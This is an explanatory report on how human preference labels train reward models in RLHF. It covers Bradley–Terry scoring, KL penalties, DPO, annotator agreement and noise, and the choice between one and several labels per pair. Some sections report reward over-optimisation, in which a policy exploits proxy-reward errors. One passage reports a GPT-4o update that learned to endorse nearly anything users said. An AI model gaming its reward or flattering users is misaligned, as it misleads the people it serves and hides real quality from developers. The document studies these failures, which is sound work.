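# Preference labels, reward models and over-optimisation when human judgement is scarce or noisy

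## How preference labels become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't settle which of two explanations is clearer. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. OpenAI used RLHF in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts and in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The method remains in use. Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its *Claude Opus 5 system card* from July 2026.

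Training on preference labels takes three steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out for summaries of Reddit posts. First, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then use those comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they optimise the language model itself, known as the policy, to produce answers that score highly.

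### From a choice to a score

Suppose an annotator compares two answers, taken from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, to a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A.

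That choice is one preference label, and it records only which answer won, not why or by how much. Some companies collect more detail. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". But Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces such grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To fit that number to choices, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices relate, and nearly all of them take it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives

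P(annotator prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. Say the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so annotators should prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives an even chance and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities as they were, so a score of 1.5 means nothing on its own.

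Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one label is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. Each label shifts the difference towards the answer it favours, and the shift is larger the more the label contradicts the current scores. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A and 27 chose B, the average loss would be lowest at a difference of log(73/27), or about 1, so the reward model can in principle represent how divided annotators were as well as which answer most of them preferred.

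When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so nothing in that pair limits the difference between them. The difference is limited by other pairs in the dataset, whose answers share features with these two, and by stopping training early. Lambert says developers typically pass over the data only once to avoid overfitting. Lambert also calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation. It assumes that every answer has a single underlying quality and that annotators err mostly on close pairs, but real preferences can depend on context or be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

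### From a score to a better policy

The simplest way to use the reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to the sky question, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change, but it has to generate n answers for every prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over many thousands of prompts. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it started, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

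reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy before training. The more probable an answer has become during training, the more reward it loses, and β sets the size of this penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applies the same penalty at every token (a word or part of a word).

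The logarithm in that formula, averaged over the new policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the KL divergence without any measurement. Rank all the answers the starting policy could give by their score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random answer falls anywhere on that line with equal chance. The best of n random answers falls near the top, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is

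KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Best-of-16 therefore makes the answers it selects about six times as probable, on a geometric average, as they were under the starting policy. The value grows slowly with n, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. Selection can at most turn an even chance into a certainty, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps rising with n. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is so improbable that the n samples rarely include duplicates, which usually holds for long answers to open questions but not for yes-or-no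 replies.

KL divergences are not directly comparable between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, human judges rated the two kinds of policy about equally, but the reinforcement-learning policy had moved further from its starting point. A team that has found a safe KL divergence for best-of-n therefore cannot use the same number for a reinforcement-learning run.

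A third route has no separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the developer trains the policy on the labels themselves. The derivation starts from the penalised reward above. The policy that maximises it has a known form: take each answer's probability under π₀, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives

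r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting what remains into the loss for reward models yields a loss for the policy:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

In DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model. This saves considerable engineering work, but DPO relies on the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as the older pipeline, so scarce or incorrect labels remain a problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate at large KL divergences much as the older pipeline does, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

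### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, meant to imitate a gold reward such as the considered judgement of the people the model serves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the gold reward as a quantity that nobody ever observes, as is ordinarily true for a team training a model. Experiments on the gap between the two rewards therefore need a substitute for the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the pairs in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels and could then easily score every optimised policy by both standards. The drawback is that their gold reward is itself a learned model, with none of the inconsistency of human annotators.

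Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall. At first the two rise together, because an answer that scores better usually is better. As optimisation continues, more of each gain in score comes from cases where the reward model is wrong, since high scores are easiest to get there, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the answers stagnate or get worse. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges in 2020, and Gao and colleagues later measured how the gold reward changes as optimisation increases.

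Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that an over-optimised policy improves at the proxy objective on new prompts as well as old, so scoring a held-out set with the same reward model will not reveal the fault. Lambert's example is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI had trained it using a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model came to endorse nearly anything a user told it. Offline benchmark results were good and users in trials preferred the new version, although some expert testers had said that it felt off.

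### Scarce labels and noisy labels

A proxy reward can go wrong because there are too few labels or because some labels are incorrect, and these problems need different remedies.

Preference labels cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model can write. A dataset of 30,000 pairs, for instance, contains at most 60,000 answers. The reward model scores all other answers by extrapolating from features of the labelled ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers. The usual example is length. If the longer answer won in most labelled pairs, a score that rises with length fits the data well, and a policy optimised for that score will pad its answers. The reward models of Stiennon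 and colleagues showed a bias towards length. When an annotator had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the largest reward model they tested this way scored it higher less than 70% of the time.

Optimisation makes scarcity worse because it moves the policy away from the labelled answers. Proxy reward models can fail under heavy optimisation even when the labels contain no noise. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, the answer with the higher gold score always won, so every label was correct by construction, but limited data and small reward models were enough to make the proxies fail.

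Noise affects the labels that are collected, because annotators can disagree. Stiennon and colleagues give an example they chose for its difficulty, in which annotators compared two summaries of a Reddit post. In the post, a bride-to-be dreads shopping for a dress without her mother, fears offending her future mother-in-law, and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers most of this but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but misses the general point. Four annotators preferred the first and three the second. A single label from a randomly chosen member of this group would have had a 43% chance of recording the minority view, and the reward model would have been trained on it in the same way as on a label that everyone agreed on.

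When a dataset holds many similar pairs, random errors of this kind partly cancel and mainly shrink the differences between scores. For example, if annotators are right 75% of the time on a certain kind of pair, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.1, even if the better answer would be obvious to an expert. If errors consistently favour one kind of answer, the reward model learns them as if they were preferences. Annotators can also disagree without anyone being wrong, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating every split between them as logistic noise, because people differ in culture, expertise and what they know of the context.

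More pairs help against scarcity, and more labels on each pair help against noise. Both come out of the same budget.

### A budget of 30,000 judgements

If a team pays for 30,000 judgements from annotators who are right 75% of the time, about 7,500 of the labels will be wrong, and the team won't know which ones. Here the annotator accuracy, q, is 0.75, and the flip rate, 1 − q, is 0.25.

The budget is modest but realistic. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. The reward-model dataset for InstructGPT had 33,000 training prompts, and annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Three simplifications keep the arithmetic manageable: every pair has a better answer, annotators are equally accurate on all pairs, and their mistakes are independent. The first is doubtful for the wedding-dress summaries. The second contradicts the Bradley–Terry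 model, in which annotators are more accurate when the gap in quality is wider.

The team has to settle the following questions, roughly in this order, because each answer constrains the next.

1. How accurate are the annotators, given that no answer key exists to check them against?
2. Should the money buy one label on each of 30,000 pairs, or three labels on each of 10,000?
3. Which pairs should people see, and which labels can an AI system supply?
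4. Where a pair has several labels, should the team keep only the majority's choice or also the share of annotators who made it?
5. How should the training of the reward model allow for the wrong labels that remain?
6. How far can the policy move from its starting point before the gold reward stops rising, and how can the team set that limit when it never observes the gold reward?
7. What can any number of labels achieve on tasks where most annotators make the same mistake?

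## Measuring how reliable the labels are

A team can estimate its annotators' accuracy with a pilot study before it spends most of the budget. Two annotators label the same pairs independently, and their agreement gives an estimate of accuracy. Each annotator also relabels some pairs a few days later, which measures how stable their choices are. The team mixes in a few questions whose answers nobody would dispute to identify annotators who are not paying attention.

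### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose both annotators have accuracy q and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, with probability q², and also when both are wrong, with probability (1 − q)², because each pair offers only one wrong choice. The agreement rate is therefore

A = q² + (1 − q)²

Rearranging gives 2A − 1 = (2q − 1)², and so

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If the pilot finds 62.5% agreement, 2A − 1 is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, and q is 75%, so the flip rate is 25%. Annotators disagree on 37.5% of pairs, and one of the two labels is wrong in each of these, which accounts for 18.75% of all labels. The other 6.25% comes from pairs that both annotators labelled wrongly.

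A pilot of 400 pairs would use 800 of the 30,000 judgements, which the team could still use for training. Sampling error would leave the agreement rate uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so the estimate of q would range from about 70% to 79%.

The assumptions matter more than the sampling error. One assumption is that the annotators are equally accurate. When two annotators have different accuracies q₁ and q₂, the relation becomes 2A − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1). For example, someone who is right 90% of the time agrees with someone who is right 60% of the time on 58% of pairs. From that agreement rate, the simple formula estimates an accuracy of 70%, below their true average of 75%. If three annotators label the same pairs, the team can use the three agreement rates to solve for each person's accuracy.

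Differences in difficulty between pairs push the estimate the other way. If annotators always get the same quarter of the pairs right and guess on the rest, they also agree 62.5% of the time, but the formula puts their accuracy at 75% when it is actually 62.5%. Errors that annotators share also raise agreement without raising accuracy. Real pairs vary a good deal in difficulty, so a team should treat the formula's estimate as optimistic.

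### Published agreement rates

Most published agreement rates lie between 60% and 80%, but they come from different kinds of comparison. Stiennon and colleagues and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* report how often annotators agreed with one another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's dialogue data, compares annotators with the company's researchers. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared one annotator with the majority of three others. The instruction-following benchmark *HREF* (2024) has four labels for each pair and reports a leave-one-out rate, which compares each annotator with the rest. Other figures come from *Safe RLHF* (2023), the reward-model benchmark *RMB* (2024), and *TripScore*, in which Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked travel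 experts to choose between itineraries.

| Labels | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | annotator and annotator | 72% |
| | researcher and researcher | 73% |
| | annotator and researcher | 77% |
| InstructGPT | annotators who produced training labels | 72.6% |
| | a separate, unscreened group | 77.3% |
| Anthropic dialogue data | crowdworker and researcher | about 63% |
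| Dubois and colleagues | one annotator and the majority of three others | 66% |
| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% |
| *RMB* | students, helpfulness | 70% |
| | students, harmlessness | 86% |
| *HREF* | each annotator and the others | 67.0% |
| Qu and colleagues | expert and expert | 71.7% |

For two equally accurate annotators, 72% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of 83%. The 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers in Anthropic's data corresponds to about 75%, the figure used in the worked example. That conversion assumes both groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers' accuracy would be only 66%.

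The 66% in *AlpacaFarm* needs a different calculation, because a majority of three is more accurate than any one of its members. The simple formula would give 78%, but solving for the design Dubois and colleagues used gives about 74%.

Expertise did not raise agreement much. The 203 travel experts judged destinations they knew, and both itineraries in each pair had already passed feasibility checks, yet two experts agreed only about as often as OpenAI's contractors did. Qu and colleagues convert the experts' agreement rate to a reliability of about 84%, using a version of the formula for three possible answers. Screening did not obviously help either. OpenAI used a test to select its InstructGPT annotators, but the unscreened group agreed more often. The test measured sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different demographic groups, so it may not have selected people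 who would agree with each other.

Estimates of the flip rate vary far more than agreement rates do. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's dialogue data, and 48% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset, but only 6% of UltraFeedback, 4% of HelpSteer and 1% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Flagged labels may still be correct. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 samples, twice the number of training pairs in the dataset, which suggests that the program assessed each answer separately. If so, it could flag a good answer that lost to a better one, even though the annotator chose correctly.

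*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) infers a flip rate of 10–15% for the same dataset from the 63% agreement with researchers. If labellers and researchers were equally skilled and made independent errors, a flip rate that low would produce agreement of about 75–82%. For 63% agreement, the formula gives a flip rate of 25%. Estimates for this one dataset therefore range from 10% to 39%, depending on the method.

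### Why annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them gets tired, misses a sentence or clicks on the wrong answer. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed their comparisons of summaries with each other. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also gives one person a chance to persuade the other.

Other disagreements come from near ties. The same researchers, working separately, agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from an early model. When both summaries came from a single optimised policy, agreement fell to about 65%. If a team keeps collecting labels as its model improves, the later pairs may be harder to judge than those in the pilot.

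People are also less consistent with themselves when a preference is weak. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be chance, but we would expect less consistency on near ties. Under the formula, 68% agreement implies an 80% chance that a person gives their usual answer. The true chance is probably a little higher, since a switch to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch.

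A third cause is that people want different things or interpret the question differently. One annotator may understand "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive. Clearer questions can remove some of this disagreement, but not all of it. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference, which required each person to decide how much weight to give safety. Wu cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over 30% of examples showed diverging preferences, driven by systematic factors rather than random error.

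The remaining possibility is that the annotator has no settled preference and chooses only because the task requires it. The agreement rate can't distinguish this from a near tie, so researchers have looked for it in other ways.

### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their choices. The method comes from 2005 experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographs of faces. When the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, people missed 87% of the swaps and often explained why they had picked the face they had rejected.

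Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. On each trial, participants read the context and picked the better of two answers shown side by side. On half of the trials, they then saw a new page with a single answer, under a heading that described it as their choice, and had to justify it. On four of these trials per person, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or any A or B label.

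Participants reported the swap in 18 of 200 cases. The other 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. In one case, a participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

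Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described. Only 42 (21%) matched the substituted answer, as in the Lucifer example. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so these people still had some memory of their real choice. A further 71 (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either.

The 91% figure probably overstates how often participants were unaware of a swap. They counted as detecting one only if they explicitly said that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Criticising the answer was not enough. After the task, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who had reported no swaps during it. Language models did the initial coding of the justifications. Annotation platforms also often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

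The 91% figure comes from choices that were reversed on purpose, which doesn't happen in normal work, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary labels. The experiment didn't test whether participants would make the same choice again, and Wu lists that as future work. The result does weaken one common safeguard, which is asking annotators to explain their choices. If a misclick or a software fault records the wrong answer, the annotator will often give a plausible explanation for it instead of correcting it. Wu's participants also matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, less often than Anthropic's researchers had. Wu then trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels.

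### Whether a label records a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more broadly that a team should ask whether its labels are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research. In a 1964 study, Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, which suggested that they had no opinion to report. Later work found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the wording brings to mind.

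The evidence comes from two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, one annotator saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across 281 comparisons of equivalent requests, the ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

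Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% reflected no preference, 32% a preference constructed on the spot, and 9% a failure of the task, such as careless reading. They attributed the one remaining case to a real but unsettled view. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such labels are overall. Across all 683 comparisons of near-identical exchanges rated by the same PRISM annotator, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other about 80% of the time.

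Rating an answer is also harder than choosing between two. Someone who can't say whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still consistently prefer it to a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct, and that many such judgements reflect stable preferences. They expect the problem to be worst for questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or appropriate.

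One objection is that a noise model can already handle this. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and training on it is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations, but not when a choice follows the wording or the order of the answers, because a reward model should not learn those. They also say that the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, in reply to the objection that the annotators were simply careless.

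PluriHarms also found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and that removing the least consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for self-contradiction, so the scale itself may produce part of the pattern. The paper acknowledges that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

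A team could partly find out why its annotators disagree by asking each of them the same questions again. Suppose two annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. If each repeats their own choice 95% of the time a week later, most of their disagreement comes from stable differences in what they want or how they read the instructions. If each repeats their own choice only 62.5% of the time, they disagree with each other no more than with themselves, and the data contain no sign of a stable difference. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is within the usual range for agreement between different people, so inconsistency within individuals could explain much of ordinary disagreement. But the evidence for that is weak, because the figure comes from only ten people judging answers to their own questions.

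Reversing the order of the answers the second time, or rewording the instructions, would reveal choices that depend on presentation. Repetition is less useful for telling a near tie from a missing preference, since either can produce choices close to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues relied on the content to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so their classification is open to dispute. Repetition also misses stable misreadings, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "long" will still choose consistently.

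### Test questions, repeat questions and bonuses

Most teams check annotators before and during the work. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 candidates a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. *HREF* required at least 9 correct answers on 10 easy pairs. Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators to train on a shared set of comparisons, and later drew 10–20% of each person's questions from a common pool so they could discuss disagreements. For its dialogue data, Anthropic only spot-checked how well crowdworkers wrote, conjecturing that good writers would be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement.

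Checking against an expert works poorly when people may reasonably differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who pays attention to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If a share p of the population prefers the first answer, and the expert prefers it with probability pₑ, the annotator and the expert agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

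If 90% of people prefer the first answer in a pair, and the expert prefers it with the same probability, a fully attentive annotator will agree with the expert 82% of the time. Someone who answers at random will agree 50% of the time, so a modest number of checks can tell the two apart. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, the attentive annotator agrees only 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, judging one annotator reliably takes 100 to 500 checks, even under optimistic assumptions. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to label 10% to 50% of a week's pairs themselves, which defeats much of the purpose of using annotators.

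They propose asking the annotator the same question twice instead. Agreement between the two labels is then ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ measures how unstable an attentive person's choices are. With δ at 0.1, an attentive annotator repeats 95% of choices and one choosing at random repeats 50%, however divided the population is. The method depends on δ being small. If everyone in the three-day retest was paying attention, their 68% agreement implies a δ of 0.64. Repeat questions would then separate careful from careless annotators less well than expert checks on clear pairs, but better than expert checks on close ones. Repeat questions also fail to catch an annotator who saves effort by always choosing the longer answer.

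Hidden test questions use only clear cases, so legitimate differences in judgement are not mistaken for errors. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions need a near-certain answer and should look like the rest of the work. They use an existing reward model to select the pairs with the highest model confidence, and suggest that people then review the selection. In a trial with 90 Prolific annotators, they compared these questions with obvious attention checks that tell the reader which option to select. People who got every hidden question right were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than people who missed one, and the gap was wider than with the obvious checks.

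Passing these tests shows only that someone can judge easy pairs attentively. If a reward model selects the questions, the test may favour people whose preferences match the model's scores. Labellers can also learn to recognise hidden questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, mixed benchmark questions into the real work, but the two kinds became distinguishable as training changed the policy's answers.

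Teams can tie pay to these checks, but if a bonus depends on passing a threshold, annotators may do just enough to pass. In a mathematical model by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus, where n is the number of checks. When pay rises in proportion to the score, the loss shrinks as 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to a quarter with proportional pay, but to a little under half with the bonus.

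Labels from annotators with poor scores can still be useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators with low agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels that annotators had marked as low-confidence helped less than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them. On that evidence, a weak pilot result is a reason to retrain annotators or rewrite the instructions before buying the remaining 29,200 judgements, but is not in itself a reason to discard the first 800.

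## One label per pair or several

A budget of 30,000 judgements covers 30,000 pairs with one label each, 10,000 pairs with three labels, or 6,000 pairs with five. Most of the evidence favours single labels, perhaps with repeats on a small share of the pairs, but nearly all of it comes from tasks other than preference labelling.

### How much a vote improves the labels

When three annotators label a pair independently, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). Adding these gives

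accuracy of a vote of three = 3q² − 2q³

For annotators who are right 75% of the time, this comes to 84.4%. The same reasoning for five annotators gives 89.6%.

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Accuracy of the final label | Correct final labels | Wrong final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 75.0% | 22,500 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 84.4% | about 8,440 | about 1,560 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 89.6% | about 5,380 | about 620 |

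Going from one label to three adds 9.4 percentage points of accuracy, and going from three to five adds another 5.3. Taking a vote of three improves accuracy most when q is about 79%, so the annotators in this example get close to the largest possible gain. A vote of three raises 60% accuracy only to 64.8%, and 90% accuracy to 97.2%.

These figures assume that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators always label the same half of the pairs correctly and guess at random on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority vote of three doesn't raise it, because the majority of three random guesses is still right only half the time. Real preference data lie somewhere between these cases, so 84.4% is an upper estimate. Errors that annotators share reduce the benefit further.

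When annotators differ in accuracy, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives a formula for the majority's accuracy when three annotators' accuracies are evenly spaced. If they are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, the majority is right 85.5% of the time, at three times the cost of using the best annotator alone.

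### Comparing two reward models

The clearest result on this question concerns test sets. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024, revised April 2026) study how to spend a labelling budget when the aim is to identify the more accurate of two classifiers. They prove that, once the budget is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of doing so. A reward model counts as a classifier here because it picks one answer from each pair.

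Suppose one reward model picks the better answer in 73% of pairs and another does so in 70%. Pairs on which the models agree can't separate them. When they disagree, the label awards a point to one of them. With perfect labels, the better model would lead by an average of 3 points per 100 pairs. A wrong label gives the point to the other model, so noise multiplies the expected lead by 2q − 1. With single labels at 75% accuracy, this factor is 0.5 and the lead falls to 1.5 points. With votes of three the factor is 0.6875 and the lead is about 2.1 points, which is 1.375 times as large. For any annotator accuracy, a vote of three multiplies the lead by

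[2(3q² − 2q³) − 1] / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q)

This never exceeds 1.5, a value it approaches when annotators are barely better than chance.

The team could instead spend the extra labels on new pairs. Random variation in the measured lead shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so tripling the pairs makes the comparison √3, or about 1.73, times as precise. A vote of three multiplies the lead by at most 1.5, so single labels give a more precise comparison at every level of annotator accuracy. They are also better than votes of five in the worked example, where voting multiplies the lead by 1.59 but five times as many pairs would make the comparison 2.24 times as precise.

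Suppose the team sets aside 3,000 of its judgements for a test set, and the two models make their errors independently. With one label on each of 3,000 pairs, the test picks the better model about 90% of the time. With a vote of three labels on each of 1,000 pairs, it does so about 85% of the time, and with a vote of five on each of 600 pairs, about 82%. Matching the single-label test would take 59% more judgements with three labels per pair and about twice as many with five.

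This argument compares bounds on the chance of a wrong verdict, and one bound could be looser than the other, so it isn't yet a proof. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for sufficiently large test sets using Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which that chance falls as the test set grows. For small test sets, they calculate the probabilities directly for nearly five billion combinations of settings and find that single labels are consistently best. They conjecture that the result holds at every size.

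Majority voting needs fewer labels if a third annotator is asked only when the first two disagree. At 75% accuracy this takes an average of 2.375 labels per pair, so 30,000 judgements would cover about 12,600 pairs, instead of 10,000 with three labels each, at the same 84.4% accuracy. Dorner and Hardt suggest that such schemes could make repeated labels more competitive. By the simple calculation, single labels would still do better, gaining a factor of √2.375, or 1.54, against 1.375 for the vote.

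Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions. Single labels are a poor choice if the team wants to know a model's actual accuracy, because label noise lowers the measured figure. For example, a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs would agree with 75%-accurate labels on only 65% of pairs, if the errors are independent. The result also assumes that unlabelled items cost almost nothing.

It can also fail when the label errors favour the worse model, which could happen if that model had trained on part of the test set and learned its wrong labels. Enough of these errors would put the worse model ahead on average, and more single labels would only increase confidence in the wrong result. Voting could reverse that result by correcting the labels. A similar problem could arise if one reward model shared the annotators' bias towards long answers, though voting would help only if most annotators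 were not swayed by length on most pairs. The last exception is when voting improves labels much more on the pairs that the better model gets right.

The theorem applies to comparing two finished models on a test set. It does not cover training, where wrong labels change the model itself.

### Training on the labels

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) is the study closest to the team's question. It held the number of annotations at 12,000 and compared labelling 12,000 items once with labelling 4,000 items three times. The labels came from existing datasets with several human labels per item. Chen and colleagues trained three language models of very different sizes on four tasks: detecting offensive text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment and answering questions about news articles. They also trained on 12,000 items with the datasets' final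 labels, many of them majority votes, without counting the extra annotations towards the 12,000.

| Task | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, vote of three | 12,000 items, final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive text | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| News questions | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

These scores are averages over the models. Single labels also scored higher in each of the 11 combinations of model and task that Chen and colleagues tested, although some gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially for news questions. The last column helps explain why. Cleaning the labels on all 12,000 items would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so voting could do little to make up for losing two-thirds of the data.

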